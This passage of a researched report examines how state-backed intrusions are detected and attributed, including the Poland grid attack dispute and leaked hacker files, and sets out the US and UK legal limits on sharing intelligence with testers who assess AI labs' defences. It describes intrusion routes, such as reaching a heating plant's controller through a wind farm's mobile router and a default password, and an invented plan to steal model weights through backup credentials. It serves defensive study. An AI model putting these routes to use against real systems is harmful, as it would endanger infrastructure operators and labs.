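In most of these cases, someone on the victims' side noticed the intrusion first. The State Department did so with a log, CISA's hunters by searching a network, and Proofpoint with an email filter. The government's best-documented contribution came next, when it used its legal power to get copies of servers that the hackers had rented. Investigators learned much more about Storm-0558 and Salt Typhoon from those copies. A security firm can see a connection to such a server, but it has no right to demand a copy of its disk.

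Security firms and governments usually share the work of identifying hackers. Firms group the intrusions and give the hackers a label, often linking them to a country. Governments confirm the country and sometimes identify an individual, as the FBI did with Obrezko.

WannaCry reverses part of this pattern, since security firms were confident about which country was responsible before the intelligence agencies were. The Dutch operation against APT29 doesn't fit the pattern at all, because intelligence agencies had the first lead.

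The State Department is part of a government, but it caught Storm-0558 as a Microsoft customer with a good alarm, so it doesn't fit either side of the usual argument. Victims often discover intrusions themselves; about half of Mandiant's investigations, many of them into criminals, began that way. The department stood out because it had money for the log and a staff with three years' experience of suspicious mailbox access.

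### What a count of known cases leaves out

A count of first finders would favor security firms and their customers, but it would not prove that they beat the intelligence agencies, because firms gain from publicity while agencies protect their sources. A government may also stay quiet because disclosure could make it look weak or cause panic, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out.

This can badly distort a count. Suppose firms and agencies are each the first to find 30 intrusions. The firms publish 80% of theirs, and the agencies let 10% of theirs become known. The public sees 24 discoveries by firms and three by agencies, so the firms seem to have found eight times as many when both found the same number. If the agencies reveal only 5%, their three known discoveries would represent 60 real ones, twice as many as the firms found. Nobody outside the agencies knows the true percentage,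 so counting published cases can't show who finds more.

Firms tend to publish their findings and agencies tend to keep theirs secret, but there are exceptions. The AIVD has published advisories on Chinese attacks on equipment at the edge of networks, Iranian malware aimed at dissidents, and Russian attempts to take over Signal and WhatsApp accounts. Proofpoint waited about ten months to publish. Firms also share early findings with one another and coordinate their announcements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so the first company to publish may not have been the first to notice an intrusion.

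Victims are probably the most undercounted group among those who find intrusions first. A company that catches spies in its own logs has less reason to publicize it, because it has no security product to advertise and may have customers to reassure. We know so much about Big Yellow Taxi largely because the intruders read a cabinet member's email and a government board investigated.

The list is also skewed toward intrusions that succeeded, because those are the ones that become famous. If an agency reads the order to steal from the turbine maker and the company blocks the email in time, the case will get little attention even if the agency discloses it. The hackers in all of these cases got in before anybody noticed them, but that is little evidence of how often agencies or firms stop an intrusion at the start.

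Storm-0558 shows that a customer can catch state hackers whom its supplier and the intelligence agencies have missed. An agency's silence about an intrusion is much better evidence that it didn't know when the victim is its own government than when the victim is, say, a turbine maker. If the NSA had known about Storm-0558 and kept quiet, it would have been letting China read the mail of officials who were preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing, while government threat hunters sat in the same department. The same reasoning applies to Salt Typhoon, whose hackers reportedly got into the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. These cases reveal gaps in what the agencies saw, but not how common such gaps are.

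The evidence of what each side added within a case is also still partly reliable despite the bias. Copies of the hackers' servers revealed victims whom the first finder had not seen, and a firm's records helped the agencies identify the people behind WannaCry. These facts hold however many other operations remain secret. But those involved could leave things out of their accounts. The published accounts of Storm-0558 and Salt Typhoon contain no intercepted messages from Beijing, perhaps because there were none, or perhaps because nobody was allowed to mention them.

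## What have leaks and disputed attributions shown about each side's accuracy?

Most accounts of past intrusions come from the firms and agencies that investigated them. Leaked records allow a more independent check because hackers or spies wrote them for their own use. If a firm concludes in 2019 that one group carried out two sets of intrusions, and the hackers' chat logs appear online in 2024, anyone can check the firm's conclusion against the logs.

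Leaked files can test only judgements published before the leak, because firms read the files too and a later report that agrees with them proves little. Whoever leaked the files may have removed some or invented others. Organisations that lose their files may also be more careless than most, which would make their hackers easier to catch, so firms could look more accurate on these groups than they usually are.

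### What the NSA could recognise

In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a large collection of NSA files. Paganini (2018), in *Leaked NSA dump contains tools developed by NSA Territorial Dispute*, reported that the research group CrySyS Lab and the company Ukatemi had found scripts in it for tracking other states' hackers. An NSA unit known as Territorial Dispute had written them.

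The scripts are a rare record of what an intelligence agency could recognise at a particular time. To compare the NSA with the firms, a researcher can find the first public report that mentions each trace the scripts look for, and check whether that report is older than the scripts. If the first report came years later, the NSA could recognise the hackers who left that trace well before the public could.

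That still wouldn't prove that the NSA was ahead of the firms, which also keep findings to themselves. A group's absence from the scripts wouldn't prove that the agency was behind either, since it may have known about hackers whom these scripts didn't need to detect. The scripts are also better evidence of detection than of attribution, because an agency can reliably recognise a piece of malware without knowing who wrote it.

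### i-Soon's price list

In February 2024, somebody leaked documents and chats from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Because these were the hackers' own records, they can be used to check what outsiders had inferred about them. The security company SentinelOne thought the documents had been selected to embarrass i-Soon, according to Tech Newsday's *Leaked documents may show the inside of China's hacking strategy*.

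The leak mostly confirmed what firms already believed about hacking techniques. The documents described i-Soon's hacking tools in some detail, and none was surprising. They also confirmed that i-Soon made most of its money by hacking for hire.

The leak also revealed the business side, which is nearly impossible to see from a victim's network. One document listed targets and fees, including $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry. US prosecutors later alleged prices of the same order of magnitude for email inboxes, but the charges became public a year after the leak, so the prosecutors had time to read it. Their case makes it more likely that the files are genuine, but it is weaker evidence that American investigators had known the details independently.

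In another leaked chat, an i-Soon employee had hacked a university that wasn't on the target list, and a supervisor called it an accident. Such cases can mislead anyone who infers a government's plans from its hackers' victims. A security firm that found i-Soon in that university's network would naturally have looked for a reason why China wanted the university's research, even though there may not have been one.

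The leak may also connect i-Soon to hackers that Citizen Lab called Poison Carp. A 2019 Citizen Lab report described their attacks on Tibetan groups, in which a single tap on a link could compromise a phone. Will Thomas, a researcher at the company Equinix, found an internet address in the leaked files that matched a domain from that report, according to Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024). Firms have tracked i-Soon under at least three other names. If the match does link i-Soon to Poison Carp, one contractor accounts for at least part of what looked like four groups.

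One address is weak evidence of a link, though, because hackers rent servers and give them up, and contractors share them. The analyst Mei Danowski told Krebs on Security that the chats showed a very competitive industry whose companies constantly poach each other's employees and tools, and that telling one hacking group from another was getting harder. Poison Carp may have been i-Soon, or a competitor that i-Soon later hired people from. SentinelOne saw the leak as a unique chance to re-examine old attributions, but it may also show that some of them can't be clearly resolved.

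### Charming Kitten's receipts

Files that leaked in 2025 seem to come from Charming Kitten, an Iranian group also called APT35. DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* describes how the group paid for its servers. The group used dozens of disposable aliases, renting a cheap server under each one and paying in cryptocurrency, and the receipts looked like an ordinary freelancer's. To an outsider, the activity looked like the side projects of many hobbyists, but inside the organisation each alias corresponded to an order and a check by a supervisor.

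If the files are genuine, they show how firms could wrongly split one group into many. An analyst who grouped servers by the name and payment details of whoever rented them would get dozens of tiny clusters. The files may also show that two names belong to one operation. DomainTools uses them to connect Charming Kitten to Moses Staff, a name that had appeared on attacks against Israeli organisations, and calls Moses Staff the group's "hidden hand".

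These conclusions deserve less confidence than the ones about i-Soon, where criminal charges followed. Iran has many enemies with a motive to alter such files. A match with an already published domain would prove little, because a forger could have copied it. Matching the receipts against hosting companies' own records would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders can't see those records.

Evidence that Iran uses contractors for hacking predates this leak. Recorded Future's *Leaks and Revelations* (2024) used earlier leaks to describe a network of companies around the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. It links the organisations and contractors in that network to attempts to interfere in the 2020 US presidential election and attacks on American financial institutions.

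### Sony and the evidence officials couldn't show

Accuracy is harder to judge from disputed attributions than from leaks, because the hackers' own records usually stay hidden. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, outsiders who doubted the US government's attribution to North Korea were right that its public evidence was weak, but they were probably wrong about the culprit, given what the NSA could reportedly see inside North Korean networks.

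The Sony case shows how accurate an agency can be when it is already inside the hackers' networks, but not how accurate agencies are in general. Without that access, government analysts have to reason from malware and addresses like everyone else, and their public statements may sound just as firm as when they have it. In the WannaCry case, the agencies were at first less sure than the firms.

### Two Russian suspects for one attack

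On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked three kinds of target in Poland: more than 30 wind and solar sites, a large heat and power plant, and a manufacturing company. They used wipers, malware that destroys files. The investigators all suspected Russian hackers but disagreed about which ones.

In January, ESET (2026), a security company with software on the machines at one of the energy companies, attributed the attack to Sandworm with medium confidence. Sandworm is usually attributed to Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The group blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and ESET also holds it responsible for Olympic Destroyer, a wiper that hit the organisers of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Dragos, a company that specialises in industrial systems, was helping with incident response in Poland. Its *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*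 (2026) attributes the attack with moderate confidence to Electrum, Dragos' label for a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

Then, on 30 January, CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* pointed to a different group. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident-response teams, belongs to a research institute, so it is neither a security firm nor an intelligence agency. It matched the hackers' servers to a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and CrowdStrike calls Berserk Bear. This group is also known as Crouching Yeti, the group whose control page somebody bugged in 2014.

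ESET published its full evidence at about the same time, so the two cases can be compared point by point.

| Evidence | ESET | CERT Polska |
|---|---|---|
| The wiper, DynoWiper | Skips certain folders and treats large and small files differently, as a known Sandworm wiper does | Some features in common with Sandworm's wipers, but too few to attribute it |
| The script that spread it | Very similar in function to one of Sandworm's, without strong similarity in the code | Same technique as Sandworm's scripts, no similarity in the code |
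| Servers | One, probably hacked | Nine addresses, plus related devices that match Static Tundra's |
| Past behaviour | No other recently active group known to have used wipers in the EU | Static Tundra is interested in energy companies but had no publicly known destructive attacks |

The disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give the evidence. All three DynoWiper samples that ESET describes also appear in CERT Polska's detection rule. Both organizations had found the same hacked server, which ESET says a children's programming school in Vladivostok was using. But CERT Polska went further by buying commercial data, including records of traffic between networks, and using it to find other hacked devices that behaved almost identically. It then compared them with public descriptions by Cisco and the FBI, and consulted threat-intelligence firms about the result.

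ESET's strength was wipers. It had investigated more than ten destructive attacks by Sandworm in 2025 alone, almost all in Ukraine. This experience is valuable, but it biases attribution toward Sandworm, because a company that compares a new wiper with the ones it knows will mostly be comparing it with Sandworm's. And an analyst who argues that no other group had recently used wipers in the EU can never identify a group that is using one for the first time.

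Some invented numbers show why the servers matter so much. Suppose Sandworm had carried out 19 of the last 20 Russian wiper attacks. Before looking at any evidence, an analyst would put the odds at 19 to 1 that it was behind the next one, a probability of 95%. Now suppose the servers match another group's. If such a match would turn up in 80% of that group's attacks but in only 1% of Sandworm's, the odds become

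19 × 0.01 to 1 × 0.8, or 0.19 to 0.8

and the probability that it was Sandworm falls to about 19%. But if Russian groups often share servers, so that the match would turn up in 10% of Sandworm's attacks, the probability is still about 70%. The crux is therefore whether anyone besides Static Tundra uses those servers.

Similar habits are weaker evidence of who carried out an attack than they seem. Saha (2025), in *Advanced Persistent Threats*, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute an attack from behaviour alone, because most groups have no distinctive behaviour on record. Guerrero-Saade (2019) warns that analysts who describe a group's culture and motives may be projecting their own assumptions onto it. ESET itself listed Sandworm's past habit in Poland as evidence against its conclusion, because the group had usually spied quietly there or disguised its wipers as ransomware.

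Code will be less useful for attribution if hackers stop writing it themselves. The manufacturing company was hit with a different wiper, LazyWiper, and CERT Polska thinks a language model generated most of it. One function contained nonsensical comments and an apparent shortcut that made the function slower. The script had no distinctive features, so it was useless for identifying the attackers.

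### How the Polish dispute stands

In July 2026 the UK and EU member states took a side, attributing the attack to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. Holyrood's *UK sanctions destructive Russian cyber hackers targeting critical services* (2026) identifies Centre 16 as the FSB's signals intelligence arm and lists Static Tundra as one of its names. Poland's foreign ministry welcomed the allied statements. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports that the Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out cyberattacks, and that President Putin had called European accusations baseless the month before.

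ESET and Dragos haven't changed their attributions. In June 2026 the Polish article *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę* described a new report in which ESET still attributed DynoWiper to Sandworm with moderate confidence, and in August Dragos's article still named Electrum.

Both attributions could be partly right. ESET blames Sandworm only for the wiper and says that another group may have broken in first. ESET saw this happen in 2025, when a group known as UAC-0099 broke into organisations in Ukraine and then handed them over to Sandworm. But CERT Polska says that the hackers in Poland used servers like Static Tundra's throughout, including when they connected to deliver the wiper. If Sandworm took over halfway, it kept using the other group's servers. A simpler explanation is that Static Tundra ran the operation and Sandworm at most supplied the wiper. CERT Polska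 couldn't determine whether Sandworm took part.

Dragos's judgement is harder to count as partly right, because it held Electrum responsible for the whole attack. Even so, one apparent mistake at moderate confidence is weak evidence about a firm's accuracy. If "moderate" means roughly a 65% chance of being right, about a third of such judgements should turn out wrong. Grading a firm fairly would require dozens of its judgements and reliable evidence of whether each was right.

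The governments gave no probability and published no evidence for the link between the attack and Centre 16. They may have had intercepted messages, or they may have relied largely on CERT Polska, which had identified the group more than five months earlier. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* statement referred to sabotage of heat and power "plants", plural, before CERT Polska had published anything about a second plant. Officials evidently knew more than the public, but they could have learned it from CERT Polska.

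Governments offered much more detail about the organisation behind the group. The European Union said that Centre 16 controls several hacking groups, including Turla, which security firms track separately. The Record reported that French authorities listed 11 of the centre's interception sites, singled out a unit that they said focuses on France, and named two Russian companies that allegedly support it. Security firms can rarely get this kind of detail from victims' machines, and outsiders can't easily check it.

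Officials were less consistent about what the attack did. Poland's prime minister said the electricity system was never at risk, while another minister said the country came "very close" to a blackout. According to the British statement, 500,000 people could have lost electricity, but The Record described a threat to their heating.

### Which mistakes would spoil a test

An error about techniques does the most damage to a test. The rival investigators agree on the main techniques used in Poland. The hackers gained control of the system that manages a company's Windows accounts and used it to send the wiper to the company's computers. A tester can copy that without deciding whether the FSB or the GRU was responsible.

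The larger error about techniques in Poland was an omission. On the same morning, a steam turbine stopped at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Maintenance was under way, so staff blamed a contractor and reported the failure only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack and spent more than three months proving it. In CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) it describes a route that it believes nobody had seen in a real attack before:

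1. The hackers entered a wind farm through its firewall and found a mobile-network router there.
2. The router gave them access to a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with energy sites.
3. On that network they found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password.
4. They used the controller to explore the plant for a week, then shut down the turbine and the water treatment system.

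Afterwards the hackers damaged the controller and reset other devices to destroy the logs, but one router kept a record because its older software preserved some events through a reset. Without that record, investigators might never have worked out the route. The report recommends that red teams include private mobile networks in their tests. It doesn't discuss who the hackers were, but testers have almost no need for that information.

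Grouping errors matter when testers want to imitate one particular opponent. If analysts have merged two groups, the tester will imitate an attacker with a combination of skills that neither group has alone, though this is harmless if the two really cooperate. Splitting one group into several is more dangerous, because testers may prepare for an opponent much weaker than the real one. Somebody who read about i-Soon under four names, for example, might picture four small teams with a few techniques each.

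Naming the wrong organisation is usually the least harmful mistake, because a server responds to the same command in the same way whoever sends it. It can still mislead testers about what the attacker wants. Before December 2025, nobody had publicly tied Static Tundra to a destructive attack. John Hultquist of Google said that the group had always had the means, but that it was unclear whether it had the motive. A tester imitating the group from its record would have copied some files and left quietly. Testers at an AI lab could make a similar mistake if they ruled out a capable group because its known victims were all power companies.

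## What may an intelligence agency legally tell a private tester?

American law gives a private tester two ways to learn what an agency has found inside hackers' machines. The tester can qualify to read the classified report, or the agency can write an unclassified version. Qualifying is slow, and a qualified tester still can't share the report's contents with most clients. The agency can share the unclassified version with anyone who needs it, but only after removing whatever might expose its source.

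### Two layers of secrecy

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the general rules on government secrets. Authorised officials may classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. They mark it Confidential for ordinary damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave" damage. A report drawn from a hacker's own workstation is likely to be Top Secret, even if the hacker's methods are ordinary, because it proves that somebody was reading the hacker's files.

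Section 798 of the federal criminal code also specifically protects communications intelligence. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully passes such classified information to an unauthorised person can go to prison for up to ten years. The section covers American interception methods and whatever the agencies learn by intercepting the communications of a foreign government or people acting for it, which would include a hacking contractor's messages to the officer who hired it. Prosecutors don't have to show that the speaker meant to harm the country, so an analyst who informally briefed a tester to help an AI lab would still be taking a serious risk.

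### Who can qualify

*Access to Classified Information*, a 1995 presidential order, requires both officials and contractors' staff to have a clearance based on a background investigation, a "demonstrated need-to-know", and a signed nondisclosure agreement. Testers most often overlook the need-to-know condition. A clearance makes someone eligible to receive secrets in general, but whoever holds a particular secret must still decide that the person needs it for official work. For signals intelligence, the tester usually also needs admission to a compartment (a restricted category with its own agreement) and has to read the material in a specially secured room.

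The tester's employer also needs a clearance, called a facility clearance. Under the federal rule for contractors (Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations), a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company and show that it needs access to classified information for government work. The government also checks whether foreign owners could influence the company.

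A testing firm paid by an AI lab has no government contract and therefore no obvious sponsor for a security clearance, even though its work may matter a great deal to national security. The Department of Homeland Security can clear some companies under its critical infrastructure programmes. AI is not one of the sixteen infrastructure sectors, though a lab could argue that it belongs to the information technology sector.

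Even a cleared tester at a cleared firm may need permission from the agency that produced a classified report to see it. Since 2009, an agency that receives a classified report has by default been allowed to pass it to another agency, or to certain American organisations outside the federal government, if the recipients meet the conditions for access. But the originating agency can mark a report "originator controlled", and then nobody may pass it on without that agency's permission. An FBI agent who wants to share such a report from the NSA to help a lab must ask the NSA first.

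Most foreign nationals can't qualify. The 1995 order reserves clearances for US citizens. It allows limited access for foreigners with special expertise, but only for a specific project and only to material that the US would release to their country. The contractor rules bar foreigners with this limited access from seeing any intelligence information. Agencies also mark many documents NOFORN, meaning not releasable to foreign nationals. The NSA's rules for handling Section 702 data carried this marking until the government released them.

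AI labs and security firms hire from all over the world, so a lab may not be able to let its best engineer attend the briefing. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, expects the cleared group at AI companies to stay small and limited to citizens. She considers it neither realistic nor appropriate to spread sensitive information widely through companies that employ non-citizens.

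### One tester, two clients

Suppose a tester works for the Defense Department in the spring and reads a secret report on how the turbine thieves break into backup systems. That summer, an AI lab hires the same tester. The lab also has backup systems, but nobody there has a clearance.

The tester can't tell the lab about the report. The tester's need to know came from the Defense Department contract and doesn't extend to work for the lab, and the lab's staff meet none of the three conditions. The nondisclosure agreement still binds the tester after the contract ends. If the information came from intercepted messages, Section 798 may also apply.

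A tester who used the technique without explaining it would still reveal it. The lab's logs would record each command, and its engineers would reasonably ask where the idea came from. A written report on the test would then explain the technique to people who aren't allowed to know it.

The tester can't forget the secret report, however, and much of what it describes may already be in public accounts of other intrusions. The safest course is to build the lab's test from those accounts and record which one supports each step. A leaked copy of the secret report wouldn't be a safe source, because leaking a report doesn't declassify it. The choice of techniques remains a grey area, because a tester who knows from the secret report which of fifty public techniques the thieves prefer will find it hard to ignore that knowledge.

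### The lawful ways down

Declassification is the most complete solution. The agency that classified the information can decide that it no longer needs protection or, in exceptional cases, that the public interest outweighs the harm from disclosure. Officials usually release only part of a document.

The government did this with the surveillance court's March 2025 opinion on Section 702. According to ODNI (2025), five other agencies and departments helped decide which passages had to stay secret, and reviewers also checked that nobody was using secrecy to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment. The opinion came out on 12 September, almost six months after the court issued it. ODNI released the legal reasoning but held back many details of "specific targets, techniques, and technology". Lawyers can still use a court opinion without those details, but an intelligence report on hackers would be much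 less useful to a tester without them.

A tearline is a releasable version of a secret report. The agency writes both together, which avoids much of the delay. The name comes from the line on the page below which the releasable part could be torn off. Intelligence Community Directive 209, from 2012, covers how agencies write and distribute tearlines. A tearline has to convey the substance of the report without revealing the source or the method. Some are unclassified, but others are only lowered from Top Secret to Secret, so an uncleared tester can't read them.

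In a short-term read-in, an agency gives someone access to a particular secret for a particular purpose. The 1995 order allows temporary eligibility in exceptional circumstances while a background investigation is under way, and limits it to identified information. In an emergency, Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head authorise disclosure to people who would not otherwise be eligible, in order to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency head would judge whether an attempt to steal model weights meets that standard. The information stays classified after it is disclosed, so a tester can't put it in a report for the lab. Hersman wants AI companies to have a small core of cleared experts, with one-time read-ins for the most sensitive subjects.

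Warnings to victims have a different basis. Executive Order 13636 (2013) required officials to produce unclassified reports on cyber threats to identified targets, and to get them to those targets quickly. It also allowed classified reports to go to infrastructure companies cleared to receive them. The better-known "duty to warn", in Intelligence Community Directive 191, covers threats of killing, serious injury and kidnapping, so it doesn't oblige an agency to warn a company that spies are about to copy its files. A lab that receives a warning can normally show it to its testers, unless the agency has attached conditions.

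Public advisories reach the most people. CISA's founding statute gives it the job of sharing information about cyber threats with organisations outside the federal government, and the 2015 sharing law adds procedures for doing so. The originating agency must still agree to the release of anything secret.

The 2013 order also expanded the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services programme, in which the government gave classified indicators to cleared internet and security providers. The providers used them to block malicious traffic for customers, who never saw the indicators themselves. This protects customers well against known servers, but a tester learns at most that a connection failed.

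### What the Section 702 procedures allow

An agency faces further restrictions on material it collects under Section 702. The court approves "minimization procedures" that limit what each agency may do with information about Americans. The law counts an American company as a "United States person," so these procedures protect an American AI lab much as they protect a citizen.

The FBI's *Section 702 Minimization Procedures* (2024) allow the bureau to pass some information to companies and people who have suffered a computer intrusion or might suffer one, and to private bodies "capable of providing assistance in mitigating or preventing such intrusions or attacks", such as internet security companies and internet service providers. The information must be foreign intelligence, something needed to understand foreign intelligence, or evidence of a crime, and the FBI must reasonably believe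 that it may help prevent or limit an intrusion. Where reasonably practicable, agents should leave out details that identify Americans, unless the recipient needs those details to help.

An AI lab that foreign spies want to steal from would seem to fit the first group, and a firm testing its defences could fit the second. The wording doesn't mention testers, but the better reading is that a test can count as prevention, especially if the lab fixes the flaws it reveals. A cautious lawyer might still object that a test imitates an intrusion instead of stopping one. The clause only permits sharing, so neither the lab nor the tester can demand information.

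The minimization procedures protect Americans' privacy. Even when they allow an agency to share information, an uncleared tester can't receive it if it is still classified to protect the agency's source.

A second clause covers serious economic or physical harm more generally. The FBI must report each disclosure under that clause to the Justice Department within ten business days, and the department then informs the court. The clause on intrusions doesn't require these reports, so it is easier for agents to use and harder for outsiders to monitor.

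*Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) has no equivalent clause on private companies. The NSA may circulate a report that mentions an American company if it replaces the name with a generic term. It can generally include the name only if the recipient needs it for "official duties" and there is a further reason, such as evidence that a foreign power is spying on the company. It can also include the name if the company consents. A tester who isn't working for the government will struggle to show that they need the name for official duties, but a lab could agree to let the agency discuss the lab's own case with its testers, though not the cases of the hackers' other victims.

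The NSA can more easily share communications that concern only foreigners. It may do so in any form that other laws and policies allow, so classification is the main barrier to passing on a hacker's commands. The NSA may also give the FBI unprocessed data on targets that the bureau has identified, and the FBI then follows its own procedures, including the clause on intrusions. An NSA discovery can therefore reach a private company through the FBI.

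If officials decide that the NSA should never have targeted an account, the agency must recall the reports based on that account, normally within 30 days, and tell recipients not to use them for any purpose. A tester who had used such a report to plan an exercise would have to drop the parts that relied on it.

These quotations come from the July 2024 texts. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes the few revisions made the following year. They concern lawyers' communications, the vetting of travellers and some details of CIA practice, and don't change the FBI's clause on intrusions. The public can't yet check what the court decided about the latest procedures, because the opinion behind the March 2026 approval hasn't been released. EPIC is suing ODNI to obtain it.

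In The Cipher Brief, a former FBI official describes a warning based on this kind of material. After Chinese hackers broke into a major American transport hub, Section 702 intelligence helped the bureau identify the affected equipment, tell the operators about the specific weakness and help them close the way in. According to the article, malicious hackers have made up more than half of the FBI's Section 702 targets over the past decade. The article defends Section 702, so it features a success, but it shows that a warning can be specific enough to act on. The hub's own testers could have started from that weakness and looked for others like it.

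### From a workstation to a public advisory

In an invented sequel to the turbine theft, the same contractor gets an order for an American lab's model weights. An agency is inside the workstation of one of its hackers, and on 4 March it writes a Top Secret report containing:

- the officer's message, which offers triple the usual price for delivery by the end of June;
- the hacker's name;
- the names of the lab and two other American targets;
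- a script for stealing a backup administrator's password and copying the weights in small pieces at night, with a spelling mistake in one command;
- the hacker's note to stop for two weeks if an alarm goes off;
- a domain that the hacker registered the day before.

A week later the agency approves an unclassified tearline for the lab and its testers. It warns that a foreign government's hackers intend to steal the lab's weights by the middle of the year, probably through the backup system and in small pieces.

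In May a security firm finds the new domain in a customer's telemetry. The government can now publish the domain without revealing that it came from the workstation, because the firm could have been the source. In September the government issues a public advisory that lists the domain and describes the theft of backup administrators' passwords at technology companies.

| Version | Who can use it | What the tester still has |
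|---|---|---|
| Top Secret report | Cleared people in the compartment who need to know | The exact commands and their order, the pace, the response to an alarm, the deadline, the budget and the domain |
| Tearline | The lab and its testers | The target, the rough deadline, the route through the backup system and the copying in small pieces |
| Public advisory | Anyone, including the hackers | The theft of backup passwords and an old domain |

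The agency has good reason to cut the exact script. The hacker hasn't used the script against anybody, so its spelling mistake exists only on that workstation. If it appeared in a tester's code and the hackers heard about it, they would know someone had been reading their files. The note about alarms is just as private.

A tester with the tearline can still run a good exercise. It would begin with a stolen backup password and test whether the lab notices someone copying out its weights slowly over several nights. The tester has to write new commands, which is manageable, and guess what the hackers do after an alarm, which is harder. Without the hacker's note, many testers would carry on or give up, while the real hacker would wait two weeks, by which time the lab might have closed the alert as a false alarm.

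The advisory is much less useful to this lab, because the deadline passed in June and the text doesn't mention weights. But hundreds of other companies will never receive any other version.

If the agency had learned of the order by reading the officer's account with an American email provider, Section 702 would apply. The tearline would then have to hide the names of the other two targets unless one of the conditions for naming them was met. Hiding the names could deprive a tester of a useful clue. If both targets were, say, makers of backup software, that would suggest the hackers might come in through a supplier.

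### How Britain organises it

In the United States, the NSA, which intercepts messages, has traditionally dealt with companies through another department. Its British counterpart, GCHQ, both intercepts messages and advises companies and the public, through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). According to an article from about 2017 in The Cipher Brief, some 650 people from GCHQ moved to the new centre to work directly with industry. Companies also lend the centre their own staff, often part time, and continue to pay them, under a scheme called Industry 100.

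British law is about as strict. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 allows GCHQ to disclose information only as far as its functions or criminal proceedings require, and those functions include advising on how to protect information. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for GCHQ staff to disclose intelligence without authority, and ministers can extend the same duty to others who work with the agencies. A tester on loan to the centre who reads a secret report therefore can't share it with their employer either.

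The bigger difference is that American agencies usually start with secret information and then decide what they can release. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, explained that the British centre would instead work mainly with unclassified material and move a discovery into a classified setting only by exception. This lets a company's engineer and a GCHQ analyst study the same malware from the start. The analyst may know from secret sources which parts deserve attention and can steer the work without saying why.

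### Should spies deal with companies directly?

Inglis thought Britain's plan would "radically transform collaboration between intelligence agencies and the private sector". David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, told The Cipher Brief that the centre could offer companies sensitive information and specialist advice because it belonged to an agency that breaks into systems. He called this the "poacher-turned-gamekeeper principle". Testers do much the same work, and someone who has attacked well-defended networks for a living can tell them whether a test is realistic.

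James Clapper, the former director of national intelligence, disagreed. "I don't think the spy crowd should be directly engaging with the private sector," he said. He considered the Department of Homeland Security the right "storefront". He also doubted that the British model would work on an American scale, because officials would have to choose which companies to let in.

A storefront lets companies report a break-in without wondering whether they are talking to the people who intercept email, and a department with no spying operations of its own has less reason to keep a flaw secret. But a storefront also adds delay, and the official who meets the tester may be unable to answer questions about the original report because they never saw it.

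Clapper's worry about choosing companies applies less to AI than to the whole economy, because only a few labs have weights that a foreign state would prioritize stealing. Choosing those labs would still be awkward, because a lab with regular access to GCHQ or NSA experts would have an advantage over its smaller rivals, and so would the testing firms it hired.

Rob Joyce, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and previously a senior NSA official, pointed out that companies needing the government's help have often been broken into already, so whatever an agency tells them may reach the hackers, who can then change their methods. Neither model solves this problem, and an agency should consider it before emailing a tearline to an AI lab. It could brief the testers in person or use machines outside the lab's network, but someone still has to judge whether the warning is worth the risk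 of losing the source.

Gregory Touhill, who had run the Department of Homeland Security's information-sharing centre, blamed the way agencies classify information. He told a congressional committee that officials should treat threat information as shareable unless they deliberately decide otherwise. For testers, that default might matter more than which agency contacts them, because officials could release the domain and the route through the backup system within days. Any sensible official would still keep the hacker's note secret.

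American practice has moved away from Clapper's position. By 2021 the NSA had its own centre for working with companies. The Record's *FBI releases first public cybersecurity strategy* reports that the FBI's strategy has no classified annex, and that a presidential memorandum issued the month before will let private companies take part in operations to disrupt hackers.

Hersman's proposal falls between the two models. A standing "AI Threat Fusion Center" would bring cleared people from the labs together with experts from the NSA and CIA, but would do no spying or law enforcement of its own. It would also evaluate models in secret and write tearlines for the companies. Hersman argues that it would fit NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum. She wants it to begin with biological risks, where companies and the government have no established way to share information, so testers would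 have to wait to learn how state hackers steal weights.

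## What may a security firm legally tell a tester?

Analysts at security firms can usually describe a hacker's methods without the risk of prison that an intelligence officer might face, because the firms gather most of their evidence without secret sources. Most limits on what they can share come from contracts with the victims whose breaches they investigate and the subscribers who buy their reports. Privacy, competition and export laws also restrict some kinds of sharing. In the United States, the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information lifts several of these restrictions, but it will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

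### Who owns the evidence

A victim that hires investigators gives them access to its passwords, network diagrams and email. The contract requires the investigators to keep these confidential but usually lets them retain what they learn about the attacker. Google Cloud's *Mandiant Consulting Services Agreement Definitions* counts indicators of compromise, know-how, and any tools or reports of general use to other customers as Google's own technology, but excludes the customer's confidential information. CrowdStrike (2022) treated detections and the context around them as its own data. Its software terms exclude "Threat Actor Data" from the definition of the user's data.

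In the turbine case, such a contract would give the firm the control server's address and the malware, while the drawings would remain the turbine maker's. Some evidence is harder to divide, such as the hackers' script, which may contain the names of the turbine maker's servers. The false supplier's domain is an indicator, but anyone who knows the industry might identify the victim from it. The firm should remove such details before a tester sees the rest.

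### Reports written for lawyers

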